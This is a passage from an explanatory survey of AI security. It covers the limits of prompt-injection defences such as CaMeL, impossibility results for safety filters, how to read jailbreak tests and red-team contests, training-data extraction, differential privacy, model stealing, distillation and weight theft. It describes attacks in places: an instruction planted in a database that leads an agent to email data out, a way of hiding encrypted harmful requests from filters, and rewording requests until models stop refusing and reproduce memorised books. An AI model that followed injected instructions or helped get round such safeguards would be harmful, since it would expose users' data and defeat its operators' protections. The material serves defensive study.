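CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than the content of those actions. In the schedule example, the malicious invitation can't add an email, but it can change what the email to the boss says. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states this limit formally for designs with two models and a fixed plan. An injection can't add an action, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan will then use that answer.

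A CaMeL version of the fact-checking chatbot would fetch the page, ask the second model whether the story is true, and show the user its answer. Every step would follow the trusted plan, but the hidden sentence could still make the second model confirm a false story.

If a plan contains alternatives, an attacker may also be able to choose between them. For example, a plan might archive a message if the second model labels it routine and forward it to a manager if the model labels it urgent. An injection can't add a third option, but it can make the model label a routine message urgent. Such a choice can also leak a secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a case in which the injected answer is 1 exactly when some private notes contain a 1. The program's path then reveals whether the notes contain a 1, even if the permissions on the notes work properly. *The LLMbda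 Calculus* (2026), another formal study, also reports holes in how CaMeL tracks information.

Agents that work together can lose the protection that each has alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and planned an extra email.

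Like a parameterised query, the remedy separates instructions from data. Each request between agents now has a field for each, and the software blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction field. In the test on 949 cases, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate fields. The separation works here because ordinary software enforces it before the planning model reads anything.

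Some requests do not fit this design. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the plan has to come from the untrusted text. A user may also unknowingly paste an attacker's text into their own request, and the planning model will then treat it as trusted.

### What the separation costs

A planning model that can't see the data has to anticipate what it will look like. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Using separate fields for instructions and data lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model could not look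 at an output and then decide how to read it.

Protection against hidden instructions reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since almost anything may appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write complete plans without seeing the screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

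These long plans also gave attackers more branches to exploit. The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and an agent trying to close a real notice could click the fake one and open the attacker's website. In another attack, they used gradients to compute small changes to an advertisement's pixels that misled the model reading the screen. An injection defence that relies on a vision model is therefore vulnerable to such changes too.

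Better designs and stronger models may reduce this drawback. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance with their restricted language, although they ran the experiments themselves. Tracking where data came from can also replace some human checks. Many services ask users to confirm risky actions, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that agents with such tracking needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than an ordinary agent while completing the same share of tasks.

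### Whether architecture can contain the problem

Few people in this debate expect training alone to make a language model immune to hidden instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite past experience with images altered to fool a model, and they think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. But they believe careful design may keep the whole system secure even if the model inside it is vulnerable.

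Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in the two and a half years before CaMeL. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) predicts that separating instructions from data, limiting permissions and tracking information would together eliminate a large fraction of attacks, but acknowledges that researchers must first solve several open problems, including how to produce the right permissions for each task.

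David C also recommends design measures of this kind, citing CaMeL as an early example. He endorses a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. But he regards such measures only as ways to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and he tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

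The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the problem comes from harmful actions. A company that wants an assistant to book meetings or pay invoices can restrict those actions and accept that the assistant will complete fewer tasks. The restrictions help much less when a company wants summaries, translations or fact-checks, because the user relies on the text the assistant writes. A provider has to give up the guarantee if it wants an assistant that can read anything and then decide freely what to do.

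## What filters and tests cannot guarantee

A provider that lets an assistant read anything and decide freely has to rely on filters to stop harmful requests, and on tests to show that the filters work. Attackers have defeated many published filters, but a better one may still be possible. Two recent papers try to prove that some kinds of filter will always miss something.

### A puzzle the filter has no time to solve

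In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) consider a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. The filter must accept nearly all ordinary prompts, because a filter that rejected everything would be useless. Ordinary prompts must also vary a great deal. The filter's designers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter cannot access the model's parameters and runs much faster than the model. This is realistic. Llama Guard 4, which companies use as a filter, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, because a larger filter would make every answer slower and more expensive.

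The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, then publishes n and another number, r. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which means squaring r t times in a row and taking the remainder after division by n. Extra computers hardly help a solver, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker has a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

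For example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 55 each time, and gets 16. The maker knows that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 24 after division by 40, so 2²⁴ leaves the same remainder, 16, after division by 55. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but decades of experience in cryptography support the assumption that they don't.

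The attacker hides a harmful request in the random choices behind an innocent prompt. Suppose a program writes ordinary prompts by using a random bit at each step to choose between two equally likely words. Anyone who knows the program can read the bits back from the text. Ball and colleagues found a way to make this work when the words are not equally likely. The attacker replaces the random bits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. To anyone without time to solve the puzzle, these bits look random, so the prompt looks like any other the program might write.

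A model built for the purpose can read the bits back, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. If a much faster filter could distinguish such prompts from ordinary ones, it could also distinguish the puzzle from random bits without solving it, which is assumed to be impossible. Such a filter therefore accepts both kinds of prompt at almost the same rate.

### What the proof leaves possible

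Ball and colleagues built the model in this proof themselves and gave it a special mode for solving puzzles. In an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the model's behaviour may be contrived. They argued that an outside body can't see inside the models it regulates, so its filter has to work for every model, and a single counterexample shows that it doesn't. But a developer needs a filter for only one model, and the theorem doesn't show that this model has a special puzzle-solving mode.

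The proof doesn't cover a filter that uses as much computation as the model, or one that reads the model's internal values. Ball and colleagues conclude that companies should spend at least as much on safety as on capability, and that auditors should have access to the parameters. Their conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that outside filters using less computation than the model can fail, but not that filters using more would succeed.

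The 2025 version also covers filters that can run for any feasible amount of time. In one case the attacker and the model share a secret key, and in another the attacker encrypts the request with the model's public key. Both cases require a model designed to cooperate with attackers, such as one with a backdoor.

A filter that checks answers has more information than one that checks prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, but their proof applies only to harms that take more time to recognise than the filter has. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, the theorem does not apply to a program that rejects any refund above 50.

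### Why a continuous rewriter leaves a gap

Some filters rewrite dangerous prompts instead of rejecting them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves, without using cryptography, that no such filter can simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged (utility preservation), and make every prompt safe (completeness).

One assumption is that a continuous function f gives each prompt x a danger score. A prompt counts as safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The rewriter is a function D that turns prompts into prompts. The space of prompts must be connected, meaning all in one piece.

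In the simplest case, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. The rewriter leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. Because the rewriter is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. That prompt's score is therefore still 0.5, which is not below the threshold.

The general proof has five steps:

1. The set of prompts that D leaves unchanged is closed, meaning that it contains every prompt to which its members come arbitrarily close. This follows from continuity, provided that any two different prompts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.
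2. D leaves all safe prompts unchanged, so it also leaves unchanged any prompt to which safe prompts come arbitrarily close.
3. The set of safe prompts is open, meaning that every safe prompt has a neighbourhood of other safe prompts. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. Since some prompts are safe and others are unsafe, the safe set is neither of these, so it is not closed.
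4. Some prompt z outside the safe set therefore has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Its score is at least τ because it is not safe, and at most τ because f is continuous. So f(z) = τ.
5. D leaves z unchanged, so its score is still τ after rewriting, and D is not complete.

If any one of these conditions fails, a complete rewriter may exist. In the example with numbers, a rewriter could send everything from 0.5 upwards to 0, but it would not be continuous. A rewriter could also turn every prompt into the same safe one, which would make it useless. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This makes a logical error unlikely, but it can't show that real filters meet the conditions.

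### How much of this applies to real filters

Real prompts are sequences of tokens with nothing between one sequence and the next, so they do not form a connected space and the theorem does not apply to them directly. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous score can always be fitted to a finite set of measurements. But the fitted score includes added points that nobody can type as prompts, and the unavoidable failure may be at one of those points.

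Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every dangerous one safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. For example, if it rewrites a dangerous prompt u as a safe prompt s, then u and s both end up as s. They acknowledge that this is how such a defence works, not a failure. A provider who wants to detect attacks therefore has to examine prompts before the rewriter changes them.

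Many real filters refuse dangerous prompts. A filter that accepts a prompt with a danger score of 0.499 but refuses one with a score of 0.5 is not continuous, so the theorem does not cover it. The practical difficulty is estimating the score, which the theorem takes as given, because attackers look for prompts that the filter misjudges. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to the model's design, output filters, combinations of defences and human review.

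Even for a continuous rewriter, the basic theorem guarantees only that some prompt scores exactly at the threshold τ. If a provider sets τ so low that the model politely refuses such a prompt, the theorem still holds but the failure is harmless.

To prove that clearly unsafe prompts remain, Bhatt and colleagues need the danger to rise steeply near z. Suppose rewriting never makes two prompts more than K times as far apart as they were, and never lowers a score by more than ℓ per unit of distance that it moves a prompt. Since z stays in place, a prompt at distance d from z ends up at most Kd from it, and so moves by at most (K + 1)d. Its score therefore falls by at most

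ℓ(K + 1)d.

If K and ℓ are both 1, rewriting a prompt at a distance of 0.1 can lower its score by at most 0.2. If the score rises by 5 per unit of distance, the prompt starts 0.5 above the threshold and is still at least 0.3 above it after rewriting. Bhatt and colleagues estimated roughly these values for Llama-3-8B with a hypothetical rewriter. But the condition fails whenever ℓ is as large as the score's steepest slope, so the result does not cover a rewriter that lowers danger that efficiently.

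Their experiments also show how much the results depend on the rewriter. They arranged 82 groups of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid, by how indirect the prompts were and how much they invoked authority, and scored 66 of the groups as unsafe. In the main check, the rewriter changed nothing, so all 66 stayed unsafe. They then tried rewriters that could move prompts to safer groups. When a rewriter could move prompts up to one step on the grid, 55 groups stayed unsafe. With five steps, 3 did, and with eight, none did. The theorem covers only continuous rewriters, and these are not continuous, so their success on this grid doesn't contradict it.

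### What a clean test result shows

A provider that cannot prove that its filter catches everything it should can still test it. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts independently and at random from a large collection, and the system handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 0.1%, and lower when p is higher. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

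The true failure rate may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. If it is 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 1%, the failure rate would have to be at most about 0.001%, and showing this with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 tests without a failure.

### Attackers who choose and learn

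The 0.1% limit holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, and attackers choose their own prompts. If one prompt in a trillion gets past a filter, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who works out what that prompt looks like needs only one try.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, shows how much the choice of attacks can affect the number of jailbreaks a test finds. The researchers combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area such as cybersecurity. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance produced 385. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231.

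The same search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With no successes in 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of such combinations is about 0.3%. This limit does not apply to combinations chosen by an expert or to unpublished techniques, and FAR.AI describes its own standard as a minimum.

Attackers also learn from refusals. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. A thief who gets no information until the lock opens might have to try all of them, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough. Similarly, when a small change in wording turns a refusal into a partial answer, the attacker learns that the change helped. The adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences improved in the same way.

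### Repeated tries at the same target

Treating tries as independent can also overstate the risk. An average success rate of 0.1% might mean that every harmful request has a 0.1% chance on each try, or that one request in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request has a 0.1% chance of getting it, even after 1,000 tries.

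Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled the cases in between. They assumed that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After many tries, N, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is approximately

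1 − (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of their simulations. In both columns, the average chance on the first try is 9%.

| Tries per request | Successful requests, if all have the same chance | Successful requests, if the chance varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
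| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |

The easy requests succeed early and leave the harder ones, so each extra try helps less. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success rates after 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points. A simpler method was off by about 12 points.

They also found that a provider can misjudge an attack by testing it only once per request. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Their formula applies to an attacker who keeps repeating one method, so it may underestimate the risk from someone who learns from each failure.

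### What red teams and bounties find

In red teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives the developer an example to study. If nobody succeeds, the developer learns only that these testers found no weakness with the time, access and rules they had.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents based on 22 models to violate their policies. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. That rate understates how vulnerable the models were, because it includes every failed experiment on the way to a success. Using a selected subset of the attacks, the researchers counted how many kinds of forbidden behaviour they could produce. One query per behaviour produced 20% to 60% of them, and ten queries per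 behaviour produced nearly all of them for most models. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest.

The contest shows that skilled people could find these weaknesses, but not how often criminals would succeed against a particular company, whose agents may have different tools and additional checks.

Filters and other defences can slow attackers down. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active participants. About 98% solved the introductory task, but multi-step defences stopped many of them later, and only about 34% solved the last task. Even so, one successful attacker may be enough to cause the harm the defences were meant to prevent.

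The results also depend on what the organisers count as a success. In the exercise described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested filters made by Anthropic, participants looked for a single method to get detailed answers to eight harmful questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions. This threshold suits a search for universal jailbreaks, but a method that worked on only five questions would not count as high-risk, even if one of them was the question a real attacker cared about.

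In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI raised its rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. If nobody claims such a reward, finding a flaw may cost more than the reward, or perhaps few skilled people have looked, or someone has found a flaw and kept it secret. If somebody claims it, the company can fix that flaw but still doesn't know how many remain.

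FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its own basic set of attacks cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that resisted, it could only estimate that the cost was above $14,200, because the search never succeeded.

### Three claims about impossibility

Three claims are easily confused: that no finite test can prove the absence of weaknesses, that no filter of a certain kind can catch everything, and that no AI system can be secure. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that the argument by Ball and colleagues concerns filters with fewer computational resources than the model. But the headline omits this condition, and the article ends by suggesting that attackers will get through any defense companies build.

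The limit on testing applies to any system with more possible inputs than people can try, including ordinary software. This limit does not mean that a weakness exists. A proof can sometimes provide a guarantee that testing cannot, as formal verification does for some small networks.

The theorems about filters apply only to one component, under stated conditions. A provider can use a different kind of filter, train the model to refuse, or limit what the system can do. Even if every filter missed some harmful prompts, the rest of the system might still prevent the harm.

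Neither the filter theorems nor the limits of testing prove that a secure AI system is impossible. The Japanese ministries' statement that vulnerabilities "cannot be completely eliminated" comes closest to making that claim. Proving it would require showing that every possible design fails, and specifying what it fails to protect. The claim is false for some narrow aims. A correctly written program that caps each refund at 50 enforces that limit even if every filter fails.

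## Keeping data and models confidential

Checking whether an answer reveals a secret is harder for a program than enforcing a cap on refunds. Enforcing the cap only requires comparing two numbers, whereas a model can reword a secret, translate it or spread it over many answers. An AI service has four kinds of secret to protect: the data its model learned from, the abilities the developer paid to train, the file that stores the model's parameters, and whatever users and operators give the service while it runs.

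### Recovering training text from a model

A model has memorised a text if its parameters hold enough information to reproduce it. Ordinary training encourages this, because the loss on a passage is lowest when the model predicts every token correctly. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% will reproduce all 50 about 61% of the time. If it gives each correct token a probability of 50%, the chance is less than one in a thousand trillion, so an exact match of this length is strong evidence of memorisation.

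Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2021. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. The longest passage they recovered verbatim was just over 4,000 characters.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered much longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If it did, they kept asking for more without supplying further text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers randomly varied the request's spelling, capitals and word order until one version worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table shows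 the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Versions of the request tried | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the follow-up requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

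The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. They mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, but most experiments on the 11 copyrighted books still recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had been trained, and none could continue its opening.

The safeguards on these services hid the memorised text but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for shorter pieces was enough to avoid further refusals. The researchers reported the method to the four companies in September 2025, and 90 days later it still worked on some of the systems.

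A famous novel isn't a secret, and many copies and quotations of it appear on the web. A private letter that appears once in the training data is probably much harder to recover, and an attacker using this method would have to know how the letter began.

Tests for exact copies can also understate the risk. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how likely open models were to reproduce a passage with at most five small edits. For one passage, the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a near copy was 86%. The risk was generally higher for larger models.

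### Deciding whether a record was in the data

An attacker can learn something private without recovering any text. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the developer trained on it. If a clinic trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who shows that a person's record was in the data learns that person's diagnosis.

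Training lowers a model's loss on the records it uses, so an attacker can compute the loss on a record and guess that it was in the training data if the loss is unusually low. Some records, such as a form letter with one name changed, have a low loss anyway because they are easy to predict. The attacker can allow for this by comparing the loss with that of another model that was not trained on the record.

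The success of such an attack depends on both the share of members it identifies and the share of non-members it wrongly flags (false alarms). An attacker who flags everyone identifies every member but also flags every non-member, and so learns nothing about who is a member.

### A limit on what one record can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a trained model. The developer adds random noise during training, so the same dataset could produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

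Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing the record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases where the ε limit fails.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to guess "member". Then Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-alarm rate, and Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the share of members the attacker identifies, so

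share identified ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39. If δ is negligible and the attacker accepts a 1% false alarm rate, the attack can identify at most about 7.4% of members. This limit holds for any attack, including future ones, even if the attacker has the model's parameters and unlimited computing power.

The guarantee still allows some confident guesses. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The strongest attack the guarantee permits would flag about 74 members and 10 non-members, so 88% of its flags would be correct. An attacker willing to wrongly flag 10% of non-members could identify up to 74% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, and the guarantee no longer rules out an attack that identifies nearly all members while wrongly flagging only 1% of non-members. Calling a model "differentially private" therefore means little without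 the value of ε.

To obtain the guarantee, developers change how each training step uses the gradient. In the toy spam filter, one email produced rates of 1.46 for the weight on links, 0 for the weight on earlier messages and 0.73 for the constant. Together, these three numbers form a gradient of length 1.63. If the developer sets a maximum length of 1, the software shrinks them to 0.89, 0 and 0.45. It applies the same limit to every email in the batch, adds up the results, and adds normally distributed noise to each total before updating the parameters. With each email's contribution limited, the noise hides whether any one email contributed at all.

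### What the protection costs

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained from the start with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). A larger batch needs more noise for the same guarantee, but the noise grows more slowly than the batch, so it disrupts training less. Training took 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The total was roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which is a lot of computation for such a small model.

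The table compares its scores with those of two models trained without this protection.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

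The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, perhaps because many facts appear in only a few documents and the method limits what a model can learn from any one of them. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much private training reduces performance, because VaultGemma used an older design and training recipe. Its developers estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

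They also ran the standard 50-token test on about a million samples of training text. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount. VaultGemma reproduced none of the samples, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed.

Using differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute. This protects the fine-tuning examples, but the model may already have memorised private text during pretraining, and the noise added later doesn't erase it. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

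### What counts as one record

Differential privacy is defined by comparing datasets that differ in one record, but the developer decides what a record is. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software that prepared the data could combine several short documents into one sequence or split a long document across several sequences. It could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

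The guarantee is therefore weaker for a whole document. If the document fills two sequences, the combined ε can be as high as 4, and the limit on identification at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 7.4% to 55%. With three sequences, it exceeds 99%. An actual attack may succeed much less often than this limit allows, as the memorisation test suggests, but the proof no longer rules out success.

A hospital could choose a single visit, a patient or a family as the record to protect. Protecting a patient with 30 visits requires limiting the influence of all 30 together, which usually means adding more noise or using less of that patient's data. The developer also has to know which visits belong to the same person. Matching web text to individuals is often impossible, because one person may have written under several names and appear in documents written by others. If 500 pages give the same home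 address, a model can learn it even if each page has little influence.

### Copying what a model can do

Customers need a model's answers, but those answers reveal something about how it works, and a few are enough to copy a simple model exactly. An attacker can copy the toy spam filter, whose score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 3, with three queries. An email with no links and no earlier messages scores −3, which is the constant. Adding one link gives −1, so the weight on links is 2. Replacing the link with one earlier message gives −4, so the weight on earlier messages is −1.

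Nobody has published a way to copy a whole large language model this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of some models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Just before choosing a token, a language model computes a list of, say, 2,048 numbers. The final layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Each list of 100,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same 2,048 fixed lists.

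An attacker can send a model random prompts and collect the list of scores it returns for each one, until every new list is a weighted sum of earlier lists. The number of lists collected before that point equals the length of the internal list that the model passes to its final layer. The collected lists also reveal the final layer, except for the choice of coordinates inside the model.

The commercial services returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let customers add a bonus to any token's score. A large bonus placed an unlikely token among those returned, and an attacker could then subtract the bonus to work out the token's original score. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For less than $200, they found the length of GPT-3.5-turbo's internal list, and they estimated that recovering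 the model's whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

In a large model, the final layer holds only a small share of the parameters, about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. The communications ministry also recommends limiting the rate of requests and leaving word probabilities out of responses when customers don't need them.

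### Training an imitation

Hiding a model's output probabilities does not stop a competitor from training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The new model learns to give similar answers without access to the original's parameters.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks on its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. It also alleged that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

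The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, no more than a busy customer might produce, so limits on each account would not necessarily catch such a campaign. Anthropic instead looked for near-identical prompts from many coordinated accounts. It also described proxy services that replaced banned accounts with new ones and mixed the laboratories' requests with other customers'.

The allegations grew during the year. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba was more than 151 million between May and July, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which adds that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The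 same month, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint warning about distillation. MeriTalk reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies, including these four.

These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't inspect the account data behind them. The company competes with the laboratories it accuses and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. The agencies' warning supports the general allegation but does not independently confirm each count. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation is common in the industry.

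In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign copies of American models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A provider can make imitation slower and more expensive, but it cannot withhold a model's answers from paying customers.

### Stealing the file of parameters

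A thief who copies a model's parameters, also called weights, gets the whole model at once, and the provider can't recall the copy. The thief can run it without the provider's filters or account bans, train away its refusals, and use its gradients to design attacks on the original service.

The file containing a model's parameters can be surprisingly small. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Thieves could get the file by stealing an employee's credentials, bribing an employee, exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, or tampering with hardware or a supplier's code. Encrypting the stored file helps only until the service loads it, because ordinary processors need the decrypted parameters to compute an answer.

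Criminals already use some of these routes to steal data other than model weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who used one stolen developer token, a credential that gives software access to an account, to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, hackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, about seven times the size of that 140-gigabyte file.

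In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
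| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

A company can use the levels to turn its threat model into a security plan. A firm with a small model for sorting invoices may reasonably stop at level 2, while the developer of a model that could help people build weapons has reason to aim much higher.

Some protections depend on the large size of the file that holds a model's weights. A service that sends 50 answers of 2,000 characters each second needs to transmit only about 100 kilobytes a second. If its servers physically can't send data faster than that, copying 140 gigabytes of weights would take 16 days and leave no capacity for customers, so somebody would probably notice. Keeping fewer copies of the weights, and letting fewer people read them, also gives a thief fewer places to try.

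### Documents that the wrong person can search

Businesses often connect a chatbot to their own files. Suppose an orchestrator searches those files through a single account that can open all of them. An employee asks what managers earn, the search finds the salary file, and the model answers from it. The salaries leak without anyone tricking the model, because the orchestrator gave it a document that the employee was not allowed to read.

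The communications ministry recommends setting access to the retrieval store by user and role. The orchestrator then searches only the files that the person asking may open, so the salary file never reaches the model. Telling the model to keep salaries confidential is much weaker, since the employee can rephrase the question. The permissions must also cover every copy of the text, including search indexes and stored summaries. Otherwise, someone who loses access to a file may still receive passages from it.

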